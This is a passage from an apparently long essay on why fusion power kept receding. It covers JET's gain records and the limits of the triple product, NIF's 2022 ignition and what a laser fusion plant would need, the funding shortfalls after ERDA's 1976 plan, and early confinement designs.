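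They also give a much higher figure of 0.95, with an uncertainty of 0.17. This version of the gain leaves out the heating power that was still warming the plasma at the moment of peak power. Keilhacker and Watkins explain that it is the gain JET would have had if it could have kept a similar plasma steady. JET couldn't do this, and fusion power stayed above 10 megawatts for only 0.7 seconds before an instability at the plasma's edge ended the high performance. In a steadier mode, the one planned for ITER, JET produced 21.7 megajoules over three and a half seconds, but at a *Q* of just 0.18.

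The 1997 experiments also tested the physics behind Lawson's condition and gave clear evidence that a fusion plasma heats itself as expected. The team varied the fuel from pure deuterium to almost pure tritium while keeping the plasmas otherwise similar. The electrons were hottest with about 60 per cent tritium, where the heating from helium nuclei was also greatest. With that mix, 1.3 megawatts of helium heating raised the electron temperature by about 1.3 keV, in line with theory.

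At a *Q* of 0.62, self-heating by helium nuclei supplies only about 11 per cent of a plasma's heat. For decades physicists did not know how a much larger number of these nuclei would affect the turbulence that drains heat from the core. *The power plant players unlocking the grid* (Camp, 2026) describes new simulations suggesting that the extra nuclei would help, but no tokamak has yet run with helium nuclei as its main source of heat.

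JET's results were fairly predictable, too. Before using tritium, the team simulated how its deuterium plasmas would perform with deuterium-tritium fuel. For one type of pulse, the simulations gave 12.2 megawatts of fusion power from 22.0 megawatts of heating, and JET produced 12.9 from 22.4. In another comparison, the machine did better than projected, partly because it had more heating power. Forecasting the output of an existing machine with new fuel is much easier than forecasting when somebody will build a power plant, but the poor record of predicted dates does not mean that fusion physicists were bad at predicting how plasmas would perform.

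### Records since 1997

JET ran on deuterium and tritium again in 2021 and 2023 and set records for the fusion energy released in a single pulse, with 59 megajoules in the first campaign and 69 in the second. The scientific gains were only 0.33 and 0.37, little more than half the 1997 peak.

Wurzel and Hsu explain that the goals of JET's later campaigns included long pulses and ways of operating ITER, rather than records for gain or the triple product. The later gains are also averages over several seconds, whereas the 1997 record was a momentary peak, so the lower figures do not show that JET had got worse. Compared with the steady pulse of 1997, which is a fairer baseline, JET's gain had doubled by 2023 and its energy output had roughly tripled to 69 megajoules, though that is only about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat. This was still a modest advance for 26 years.

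Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator, now holds the triple product record for long plasmas. On 22 May 2025 it sustained the record value for 43 seconds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research*. Tokamaks still hold the records for short plasmas, according to World Nuclear News' *Wendelstein 7-X sets new fusion performance records*. But a power plant will need to keep its triple product high for long periods, and ITER's *Fusion world* notes that JET and the Japanese tokamak JT-60U managed high values for only a few seconds.

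Other announcements are narrower than they sound. In August 2026 the British tokamak MAST Upgrade reached its highest plasma pressure so far, according to World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026), but this was a record for that one machine. Pressure also depends only on density and temperature, so it doesn't measure how long the plasma holds its heat.

The clearest advance in gain outside magnetic fusion came from NIF, which passed scientific breakeven in 2022. The next big test for tokamaks is whether SPARC and ITER can reach the triple products their designers project, about 6 × 10²¹ for SPARC and 7 × 10²¹ for ITER.

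### Where the triple product misleads

The triple product multiplies three measurements into one number, so it can be high even when the temperature is low.

MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, reached a high triple product while remaining nowhere near breakeven. It uses a huge electric current to crush a metal cylinder filled with warm, magnetised fuel. One shot in 2018 had a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, higher than any tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's collection and about the level at which a tokamak would break even. But the fuel was at only 2.6 keV. At that temperature, deuterium and tritium react more than 200 times more slowly than they do at 15 keV and the same density. Wurzel and Hsu therefore advise readers to check the temperature behind any claim about the triple product.

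The triple product can also be misleading when a plasma is very hot. TFTR has the highest triple product of any tokamak, but JET has the highest gain. *What made TFTR supershots super and JET Hot-ion H-modes hot* (Budny, 2019) reports that the nuclei in TFTR's best plasmas reached up to about 50 keV, while the electrons reached only about 14 keV. At a given density and confinement time, the triple product is proportional to temperature. But at a given pressure, fusion power peaks at about 14 keV and falls as the plasma gets hotter. If the electrons were as hot as the nuclei, a plasma at 43 keV would need a triple product of about 8 × 10²¹ to ignite, nearly three times as much as at 15 keV.

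The two measures give different rankings even for TFTR's own shots. The shot with the record triple product released 2.8 megawatts of fusion power from 17 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of 0.16. Another shot, three months earlier, had about half the triple product but a *Q* of 0.27.

In laser fusion, the triple product stops being useful once the fuel ignites. Two NIF shots in Wurzel and Hsu's tables illustrate this:

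| Shot | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | How long the fuel held together (trillionths of a second) | Fusion energy (megajoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 1.7 × 10²² | 154 | 0.053 |
| August 2021 | 1.6 × 10²² | 89 | 1.3 |

The second shot released about 25 times as much energy but had a slightly lower triple product. Its centre had ignited, and the burn had begun to spread into the colder fuel around it. The extra heat blew the fuel apart sooner, which shortened the confinement time and so lowered the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu therefore leave later NIF shots off their triple-product charts and track them by scientific gain instead.

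Researchers also calculate the triple product in different ways. JET's team put its record 1997 plasma at 8.7 × 10²⁰, but Wurzel and Hsu's figures for the same pulse give about 4.7 × 10²⁰. Most of the difference comes from how they treat the power that was still warming the plasma. JET's team subtracted it from the heating power, which makes the calculated confinement time longer. Wurzel and Hsu count it as a loss so that breakeven means the same thing for every machine.

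Some errors are less defensible. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a design sometimes use the pulse length in place of the energy confinement time. Wendelstein 7-X had a confinement time of 0.22 seconds in 2017, so using a pulse length of 43 seconds instead would inflate the triple product almost 200-fold.

### A proxy and a necessary condition

All these results are compatible with the joke about fusion, because the joke is about electricity and the triple product is only a proxy for that. Researchers have raised the triple product by a factor of nearly a million without supplying any electricity to a grid, and in principle they could raise it further and still supply none.

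JET's record campaign gives this objection some support. About 30 per cent of the tritium that operators fed into the vessel stayed there, and 17 per cent was still inside after two months of running on other fuel. The amount left at the end of the tritium experiments was more than three times what the team had expected, because carbon films had built up in cold parts of the machine. Keilhacker and Watkins concluded that the same behaviour would leave an unacceptable amount of tritium in ITER, and that its designers would have to change the part of the vessel that handles exhaust. A chart of fusion performance shows JET's record gain but not the serious problem for power plants found there in the same year.

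Optimising for the proxy can also favour plasmas less like those a power plant would need. JET's highest gain came from a type of plasma that collapsed within a second or so, while the steadier type intended for ITER had less than a third of the gain. Researchers had good reasons to study both types.

The best reply is that the triple product measures a necessary condition. A D–T plant cannot work, however good its materials or turbines, unless its plasma is hot and dense enough and holds its heat long enough. In 1957 nobody had shown that any machine could come within a factor of a million of the required triple product. Since then, experiments have removed most of the reasons to think the plasma itself would make fusion power impossible. Wurzel and Hsu make only this limited claim. They call high triple products "necessary but not sufficient", and list affordable electricity, materials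 that survive the plasma and a sustainable fuel supply among the other conditions.

This reply is a good answer to people who think fusion research has achieved nothing, but it does much less to defend the predicted dates. The triple product measures progress on one necessary condition, which doesn't show how long the rest of the work will take, and its past growth has been a poor guide even to its own future. T-3 fell short of the target of 3 × 10²¹ by a factor of about 150,000. By 1995, 26 years later, TFTR had cut the shortfall to a factor of about four, which is almost nine tenths of the distance on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a tokamak would have reached the target before 2000, but 31 years after TFTR's record, none has.

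## The 2022 ignition result at the National Ignition Facility

NIF reached scientific breakeven in December 2022, ten years later than its managers had planned. Breakeven is a rare case of a receding fusion goal that researchers eventually met, although it was a much narrower goal than producing electricity.

### From laser light to a burning capsule

A NIF shot starts with a laser pulse of about a billionth of a joule. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), optical fibres carry the pulse to 48 preamplifiers, which strengthen it to several joules and feed 192 beamlines. Within a few millionths of a second, the beams together carry about 4 megajoules of infrared light. A final set of optics converts this to about 2 megajoules of ultraviolet light.

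The beams enter both ends of a hohlraum, a hollow cylinder of gold-lined uranium about 11 millimetres tall and 6 wide, and strike its inner walls rather than the fuel. The walls heat to more than 3 million degrees and fill the cylinder with X-rays. Converting the laser light to X-rays loses energy, but the X-rays heat the fuel capsule more evenly than separate beams would.

The capsule is a diamond shell about 2 millimetres across, with 0.22 milligrams of frozen deuterium and tritium on its inner surface. The recoil from its vaporising surface drives the shell inwards at 380 to 400 kilometres per second, according to *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024). As the shell slows to a stop, its kinetic energy turns into heat. By then the frozen fuel is 1,000 to 2,000 times denser than before, and the gas at the centre has reached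 4 to 6 keV.

Fusion begins in the centre of the fuel and produces helium nuclei. If the centre is dense enough, it stops 70 to 80 per cent of them, which heats it further and speeds up the reactions. The rest heat the surrounding cold fuel, some of which boils off into the centre and adds to the burning mass. Once this heating exceeds the energy losses, the temperature rises faster and faster and the burn spreads outwards. In the December 2022 shot, the fuel reached a temperature of about 13 keV and burned for roughly 75 trillionths of a second. About 4 per cent of it had fused when the capsule blew apart.

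Tiny flaws can prevent ignition. A pit in the capsule's diamond shell, or the thin tube used to fill the capsule, can cause shell material to mix into the fuel and cool it. If the X-rays push harder on one side than another, some of the shell's energy goes into moving the fuel around instead of heating it.

### A weapons programme's definition of ignition

NIF's main purpose is weapons research because, after underground tests ended, American weapons scientists needed another source of data on thermonuclear conditions. An igniting capsule also emits an intense burst of neutrons, which they can use to test whether a warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. On 1 October 2025, researchers exposed plutonium from an old warhead core and a new one to a shot of 3.6 megajoules, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026). Generating electricity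 is a more distant hope, and most shots do not attempt ignition.

Physicists usually say that a plasma ignites when fusion heats it faster than it loses heat. The official US definition for NIF instead requires the fuel to release more energy than the laser delivers to the target (*Q* > 1). In *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion*, Hurricane (2023), NIF's lead fusion scientist, traces this definition to a 1997 National Academy of Sciences committee, whose wording the Department of Energy adopted.

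NIF achieved ignition at different times under these two standards. A shot on 8 August 2021 met the physical condition, but it released only about 1.3 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, so it did not meet the official definition. NIF met that definition in December 2022.

### A decade late

Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012) reported that NIF's completion had slipped from 2002 to 2009 and its cost had risen from $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion. In 2005 the government had asked JASON, a group of scientific advisers, to assess a plan for ignition by 2010. In 2010 Livermore scheduled a first attempt for late that year, and independent experts thought success unlikely, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*. The formal campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition.

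The National Ignition Campaign had not come close to ignition. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside experts who examined the results that May. The laser and its instruments worked very well, but the targets reached only a tenth of the required value on the campaign's own index of progress. Simulations had predicted that these designs would ignite, or at least heat themselves substantially. But less of the laser's energy reached the capsule than expected, and shell material began to contaminate the fuel once implosion speeds passed 300 kilometres per second, well below the 370 the designers wanted.

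Officials then stopped promising a date. In May 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which funds NIF, wrote that the question was whether the facility could reach ignition in its current form, "not when it will occur". Its new goal was to find out by 2020 whether ignition was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics article *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016).

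Researchers kept experimenting and dealt with the problems one by one. They made the start of the laser pulse stronger, which made the implosion steadier but reduced compression somewhat, and fusion yields rose tenfold. They replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones and learned to shape the implosion by shifting energy between crossing beams. They also tried larger capsules, which did badly until the makers found and fixed many defects.

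In February 2021 one of these larger capsules released 0.17 megajoules. The August shot released nearly eight times as much with slightly less laser energy, but the team could not reproduce the result. In five similar shots, uneven compression and mixing cut performance by factors of about two to five. To gain margin, the researchers raised the laser energy by 8 per cent and thickened the diamond shell by 7 per cent. Their first test of the new design, in September 2022, produced a flattened implosion and only 1.2 megajoules. They adjusted the balance between the beams for the second test, which was the December shot.

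NIF has repeated the result several times. These are the first eight shots that met the official definition, with the later energies from IFPiLM's *Igniting the Future*, published by a Polish plasma research institute:

| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
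| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 18 November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 23 February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

Two more shots, in June and October 2025, brought the total to ten, a figure also given by the news site OKDIARIO. The record of 8.6 megajoules still stood in April 2026, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026).

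Debris from successful shots has also damaged the final optics, and operators temporarily lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, attributes the reduction to late funding for refurbishment and reports a plan to start restoring the laser to 2.05 megajoules in the summer of 2026. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules could begin operating in 2032 and produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy per shot.

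### From the fuel back to the grid

Most of the energy in a NIF shot never reaches the fuel. Hurricane gives approximate figures for each stage, and dividing the 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy by each of them gives a different gain:

| Stage | Energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity stored for the laser | 300–400 | about 0.01 |
| Ultraviolet light reaching the target | 2.05 | 1.5 |
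| X-rays that the capsule absorbs | 0.25 | about 13 |
| Heat in the compressed fuel | 0.02 | about 160 |

The fuel released about 160 times the energy it received. But even the record shot released less than 3 per cent of the 300 megajoules that the laser draws from the grid, and that energy came out as heat rather than electricity.

A power plant would need a much more efficient laser than NIF's. If the laser turned 10 per cent of its electricity into light and the turbines turned 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, the plant would break even at a *Q* of 24, or 25 ignoring the heat from the laser light. At NIF's best *Q* of 4.13, the laser would have to be 49 per cent efficient for the plant to break even.

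A plant that only breaks even has no electricity to sell. *Driver at 10 MJ and 1 shot/30min for inertial confinement fusion* (2024), a proposal for a new laser, puts the gain needed for fusion energy at 30 to 100. With the same efficiencies, a plant would feed about four fifths of its electricity back into the laser at a *Q* of 30, and a quarter at a *Q* of 100.

To reach such gains, a plant would need more fuel for each joule of laser energy than the December 2022 shot used, as well as a fuller burn. If all 0.22 milligrams of fuel in that capsule had fused, it would have released about 74 megajoules, a *Q* of only 36. No capsule burns completely, because it blows apart first, and NIF's best burn so far consumed nearly 12 per cent of the fuel. *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), a paper on the start-up Pacific Fusion's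 design, also concludes that net facility gain requires larger fuel masses than NIF uses.

The plant would also have to fire constantly. NIF officials once hoped their work would lead to a plant that imploded nearly 1,000 pellets a minute, according to the 2012 news story *World's most powerful laser facility shifts focus to warheads*. NIF fired 417 shots of all kinds in fiscal year 2016, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*. A plant imploding nearly 1,000 pellets a minute would reach that total in about 25 seconds. If all 417 shots had matched the 2025 record, NIF would have averaged about 114 watts of fusion heat over the year.

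Targets would have to be extremely cheap. With 2-megajoule laser pulses, a *Q* of 100 and the efficiencies above, each shot would leave about 61 megajoules of electricity to sell, or 17 kilowatt-hours. A plant firing 1,000 shots a minute would supply a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. But at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, each shot would earn only about 85 cents, which would also have to pay for the laser, the building and the staff. Each target could therefore cost a few tens of cents at most, and the plant would need 1.4 million of them a day. NIF needs only a few hundred a year, and flaws in them can still spoil a shot.

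### What reaching the goal was worth

The NIF result is evidence against the view that fusion will never happen. The committee fixed the official definition of ignition in 1997, long before the laser was complete, and nobody relaxed it when the campaign failed. NIF reached ignition without a new machine. Its laser energy in December 2022 was only about a tenth higher than it had demonstrated by May 2012, yet its best fusion yield had grown about 2,000-fold since the early experiments. Hurricane concludes that no "mystery physics obstacle" stands in the way of ignition, and that it happened under roughly the conditions that theory had predicted. Ignition took so long because it was hard to make good enough targets and control the laser precisely enough.

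A sceptic can still say that the milestone had little to do with electricity. The definition counts only the laser energy that reaches the target as input, after the laser system has lost more than 99 per cent of the electricity it draws. That is reasonable for weapons scientists, who need intense bursts of fusion and don't sell power. The planned upgrade reflects the same priorities. Thirty megajoules of fusion energy from 2.6 megajoules of laser energy would be a *Q* of about 12, half of what the plant with a 10 per cent efficient laser needs to break even.

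There is also a technical reason to doubt that the approach used to reach a *Q* of 1 can reach 100. Designs that compress the fuel very strongly should in theory burn more of it, but Hurricane reports that they have not worked as expected. All of NIF's breakthroughs up to 2022 came from designs with less compression and a lower theoretical gain. Materials seem to be stiffer than in the models, which he calls an outstanding problem.

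NIF's success removed a serious doubt about whether laser fusion could work at all, but it provides little evidence about when anyone could build a power plant. AIP's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* reports that at the December 2022 announcement, Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called laser fusion energy achievable but "very distant".

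### Who forecast it well

The campaign's planners made the worst forecast, although they had the most detailed models. NNSA official Deeney told Physics Today, in *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*, that the planners had assumed when they set the schedule that the simulations were a good guide, and that NIF would have achieved ignition if the codes had been accurate. A simulation can only include problems its developers know how to model, so a schedule based on one leaves no time for any other problems.

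Outsiders were better at predicting the next year or two. The experts whom GAO consulted in 2010 doubted that the first attempt would succeed, and the 2012 reviewers called ignition by December of that year "highly unlikely". The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) had already named the two main scientific uncertainties as the laser's interaction with plasma in the hohlraum and instabilities in the imploding capsule, and both caused problems in the campaign.

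Experts knew the obstacles to ignition but could not reliably predict how long they would take to overcome. Several of the 2012 reviewers were optimistic about ignition "within a few years", but it took nine years by the physical definition and ten by the official one. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, was too pessimistic. In 1995 he predicted that plasma instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent the symmetrical implosions NIF needed. When the NNSA published its doubts in 2016, he told AIP that they vindicated him. Symmetry was a serious problem, as he had predicted, but NIF eventually solved it.

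Ignition is especially hard to forecast because it has a threshold. In NIF's experiments, fusion yield rose roughly as the heat in the fuel's hot centre to the power of 3.3, so doubling the heat gave about ten times the yield. For years, better targets and better control produced yields far below the goal, and then modest further improvements produced a large jump. A forecast extrapolated from the 2016 yields would have been too pessimistic. But this is no reason to expect similar jumps in the rest of a power plant, because cheaper targets and more efficient lasers don't lead to further improvements in themselves the way fusion heating leads to more fusion.

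The researchers' own forecasts eventually improved. Before the December 2022 shot, they used a statistical model that combined simulations with results from earlier NIF shots. It gave an expected yield of about 2.5 megajoules and, for the first time, a significant chance of breakeven. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues attribute the improvement to modelling the variations in target quality and symmetry that had made earlier predictions unreliable. The team could do this because it had more than a decade of shots on the same machine to learn from, a record that forecasters of the first laser fusion power plant don't have.

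## The case that money was lacking

Many fusion researchers think the distance to fusion power should be measured in dollars rather than years. In 2012 a group at MIT estimated that a working reactor would take about $80 billion more in worldwide spending, or about 40 years at the rate of spending then. They said in Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions* that the joke about fusion always being decades away was undeserved, apart from a few over-optimistic predictions in the 1950s, and blamed the delay on budget cuts since the end of the 1970s. Paz-Soldan likewise argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for decades and that budgets roughly followed the price of oil.

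The MIT group backed this up with a graph now known as "fusion never". It plots four budgets that were supposed to lead to a reactor, a fifth that would never lead to one, and actual US spending.

### The 1976 plan

The budgets in the graph come from ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). ERDA, the Energy Research and Development Administration, was a forerunner of the Department of Energy, and Stephen Dean chaired the committee that drew up the plan. The planners described five levels of effort and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor:

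| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) | Average per year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-of-effort research | Might never be built | No total | – |
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 | 580 |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 | 740 |
| Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 | 920 |
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 | 20.1 | 1,550 |

All the funded paths follow roughly the same sequence of machines. On the aggressive path, which ERDA worked out in most detail, the TFTR tokamak would start in 1981. A machine to test ignition would follow in the mid-1980s, then an experimental reactor producing net electricity in the early 1990s, and finally the demonstration reactor. More money would let engineers start on a machine before they had finished with the previous one, and pursue rival designs in parallel.

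Going faster was supposed to save money. Laboratories cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run whether or not they are building anything, so a programme that finishes 12 years earlier avoids 12 years of running costs. Only the maximum effort would have cost more in total, because it nearly doubled construction spending to finish another three years sooner.

The "fusion never" level is less precise than the graph suggests. ERDA described it as research funded at "an arbitrary level" to develop basic understanding, and wrote that a practical system "might never be built" at that pace. Its planners did not calculate a threshold below which fusion was impossible. Still, Steven Cowley, the Princeton laboratory director, put actual spending close to this level, calling it about "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" in a New Yorker interview quoted by Steger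 (2021).

### The rise and fall of the budget

American spending on magnetic fusion rose from $40 million in 1973 to $316 million in 1977, a sixfold increase after inflation. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 made Congress anxious about energy, and Congress gave fusion more than the president requested in both 1975 and 1976, according to the budget tables in *Starpower*.

PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists the budget for each year. Converted to 1978 dollars, the figures can be compared with ERDA's:

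| Fiscal year | Actual (millions of 1978 dollars) | Path to a reactor in 2005 | Path to a reactor in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 332 | 303 | 410 |
| 1982 | 328 | 403 | 755 |
| 1986 | 229 | 506 | 794 |
| 1990 | 173 | 613 | 746 |
| 1995 | 166 | 600 | 1,041 |
| 2000 | 111 | 855 | – |

The programme started out on the slowest funded path. From 1978 to 1984 it received almost 90 per cent of the money that ERDA wanted in order to have a reactor in 2005, but from 1985 to 2000 it received only about a quarter of the money wanted for that path. Over the whole period the United States spent $4.8 billion in 1978 dollars, less than a third of what any funded path would have cost.

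Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, notes that the Reagan administration's first budget request, for 1982, cut renewable energy research by more than 60 per cent but raised fusion from $396 million to $460 million. The steep decline in fusion funding came later, between 1985 and 1988, and both the White House and Congress contributed to it. By then the Department of Energy (1985) had dropped the goal of building a demonstration plant by a set date and adopted the vaguer goal of developing a scientific and technological base for fusion.

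Congress cut the budget by another third in 1996. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) recounts that Congress also told the department to concentrate on the underlying science, and later to shut down TFTR. The money moved from the government's energy account to its science account. In 1999 the White House official who examined the fusion budget said that he judged the programme by its scientific excellence, as with high-energy physics, a standard that gives no reason to pay for a power plant.

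Politicians probably made the cuts mainly because oil had become cheap again and they had lost interest in alternatives, whether or not those were behind schedule. Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* puts the whole federal energy technology budget at $9.9 billion in 1978 and $1.9 billion in 1998, adjusted for inflation, a fall of about 80 per cent. Funding for magnetic fusion fell by 68 per cent over the same period.

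Funding has since partly recovered. The fusion energy programme received $790 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). That is about $200 million in 1978 dollars, or three fifths of the 1978 budget. In recent years, nearly a third of the programme's funding has gone to ITER. The administration requested $45 million less for 2026 than the programme received in 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*.

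### The rest of the world

The graph leaves out every other country, though the United States accounted for only about a quarter of world spending on fusion in 1971 and the Soviet Union for half, according to the Congressional Research Service. ERDA put the American share at a third in 1976, measured by staff time.

The MIT group's figures imply that the world was spending about $2 billion a year on fusion in 2012, or somewhat over $600 million in 1978 dollars. That is about the average annual spending in ERDA's plan for a demonstration reactor in 2005. ERDA thought that spending at roughly this rate would take the United States alone to a demonstration reactor in 28 years, but the MIT group still expected it to take 40.

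Duplication may explain some of the difference. Europe and Japan each built a large tokamak, JET and JT-60, around the same time as TFTR, and several small programmes may not be able to afford the expensive machine that one large programme could. But ERDA described the three tokamaks as complementary rather than redundant, and said coordination between countries reduced the risk of failure.

### Does money buy time?

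The funding explanation fits the forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s quite well. In 1968 David Rose expected fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003, and in 1980 Congress set 2000 as the target for a demonstration plant. The expected date had hardly moved in those 12 years, and budgets grew in most of them. It moved to 2025 during the following decade, when budgets were cut.

The estimated cost of the remaining work also did not grow, as we would expect if money was what was lacking. By 1990 the United States had spent $3.5 billion of the $15.5 billion that ERDA's aggressive path called for, which left $12 billion. That year Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues (1990) estimated in *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* that a demonstration plant by 2020 would take about $600 million a year. Over 30 years that comes to $18 billion, or about $10 billion in 1978 dollars. Dean co-wrote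 the plan, so its estimate was not an independent check.

By 2012, the estimated cost of finishing had risen, and the expected date had moved back. The MIT group's $80 billion estimate is roughly $25 billion in 1978 dollars, more than ERDA's original total, even though governments had been spending on fusion for another 36 years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the MIT estimate counts spending in every country. But ERDA designed its plan so that the United States could finish alone, so the need to count other countries' money also suggests that the cost had risen.

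ERDA's cost estimates for individual machines look much too low. The planners allowed $800 million, or about $3 billion in 2024 dollars, for the experimental reactor that would make net electricity. ITER has cost more than eight times that and will make no electricity. Even if Congress had funded the plan in full, the money would probably have run out before the demonstration reactor was built.

The planners could not have known the true price because they did not know how a reactor plasma would behave. The nuclei in the tokamaks of 1976 were at 0.5 to 1.5 keV, and a reactor needed about 10. Physicists were still looking for rules to predict how well larger and hotter plasmas would hold their heat. They discovered H-mode, on which later tokamaks relied, six years after the plan came out. Good models of the turbulence that carries heat out of the plasma came even later. In 2012 the MIT group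 still listed wall materials and the tritium fuel cycle among the unsolved problems.

ERDA acknowledged much of this uncertainty. For the aggressive path, its planners gave a date of 1995 if the research went well and 2005 if it went badly, with the same general level of funding. If both the physics and the engineering turned out poorly, they gave no date and proposed to reassess the tokamak in 1982. They also warned that their plan was not "a roadmap to be followed blindly". The popular graph shows one curve for each budget and omits these alternatives, so it makes money look like the only thing that mattered.

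Laser fusion offers a rough comparison because its role in weapons research protected its budget. Between 1978 and 1999, American spending on inertial fusion rose by about three quarters after inflation, while spending on magnetic fusion fell by more than two thirds. NIF still fell behind schedule because its planners had trusted flawed simulations, but ten more years of funding got it to ignition. The government never built a comparable magnetic fusion project, the Compact Ignition Tokamak. Dean thinks it would probably have ignited by 2004, but there is no way to check.

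The people who made these estimates had a stake in fusion funding. The division of ERDA that wrote the plan would have spent the money, and its planners needed a date close enough to interest Congress. Dean went on to run Fusion Power Associates, a non-profit foundation for fusion research and education, and later blamed a "weak-willed government" for the lack of a power plant. The MIT group, whose tokamak was facing closure, asked readers to write to Congress. None of this makes the estimates wrong, and people outside the programme accepted the basic argument. According to AIP, a presidential review panel said in 1995 that a demonstration reactor by about 2025 was reasonable if the money was available. The department's plan at the time required the annual budget to rise from $366 million to $860 million, but Congress cut the budget.

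### Forecasts that nobody paid for

Defenders of the field have a good argument that missing the dates of 1998 and 2000 doesn't show ERDA's forecast was wrong, because the forecast was conditional. ERDA's planners wrote that other people would decide how much the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, and they gave a different date for each decision. Congress then wrote a date into the act of 1980 but did not provide the money to meet it, and the date became well known without the condition attached to it.

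The funding shortfall doesn't show that the original cost estimate was right. Without full funding, the forecast was never tested, so it can't support the claim that fusion would have arrived on time with enough money. The evidence is mixed. The estimates held up until about 1990, but later costs suggest that the original price was far too low. A lack of money also doesn't excuse the forecasts of the 1950s. Homi Bhabha's 20-year forecast did not depend on a budget, and the main obstacle then was that plasmas leaked heat much faster than physicists had hoped.

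If a goal recedes mainly because money is lacking, the rate at which its predicted date slips should depend on the size of the shortfall. Suppose planners have correctly estimated the cost of the remaining work and keep assuming a certain budget, but the programme receives only a share *s* of it. Each year it completes *s* years' worth of planned work, so the stated wait shrinks by *s* years and the predicted date slips by 1 − *s* years. Between 1978 and 1998, American magnetic fusion received about 30 per cent of the money on ERDA's aggressive path, so its date should have slipped by about 0.7 years per year.

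The American date slipped by 2.5 years per year in the 1980s, which is impossible under these assumptions because *s* can't be negative. Either the work had become more expensive or the planners had started to count on smaller budgets. They were certainly counting on smaller budgets by 1990, when Baldwin and colleagues proposed $600 million a year, worth less than half the average annual budget on the aggressive path.

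A severe shortfall should do more damage than the formula implies. Salaries and running costs are paid first, so a programme with 30 per cent of its planned budget may have almost nothing left for new machines. *s* can then fall close to zero even while researchers continue to publish good work.

If a lack of money caused the delays, the date should soon stop slipping once funding is restored. It won't return to where it was unless the new budget exceeds the old plan, and extra money can help only up to a point. The MIT group doubted that anyone could build a working reactor in under ten years even with unlimited funds, because training people takes time and some machines have to be built before others. The clearest evidence against this explanation, in fusion or any other field, would be a programme that received the budget its planners asked for and still missed its dates for years.

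## The case that one design was chosen too early: the T-3 tokamak and after

More money brings a power plant closer only if researchers spend it on a design that can become one. Since about 1970, most of the money for magnetic fusion has gone to tokamaks. According to this explanation of the delays, physicists settled on the tokamak after one dramatic measurement, before they knew what a tokamak power plant would be like or how good its rivals could become.

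### Three leaky designs

Before 1968 fusion laboratories worked mainly on pinches, mirrors and stellarators, and all three lost heat much faster than their inventors had hoped.

A pinch drives a strong current through the plasma, and the current's magnetic field squeezes it. Any small bend in the plasma column concentrates the field on the inside of the bend, which pushes the column further out of line until it hits the wall. ZETA, the British machine behind the 1958 false alarm, was a ring-shaped pinch with an extra magnetic field around the ring to stiffen the column.

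A mirror is a straight tube with a stronger magnetic field at each end. Most particles slow down as they enter the stronger field and turn back, but those moving nearly parallel to the tube escape. If the field is *m* times as strong at the ends as in the middle, the share that escapes immediately is 1 − √(1 − 1/*m*), which is 29 per cent when *m* is 2 and still 5 per cent when *m* is 10. Collisions then keep deflecting others onto escape paths.

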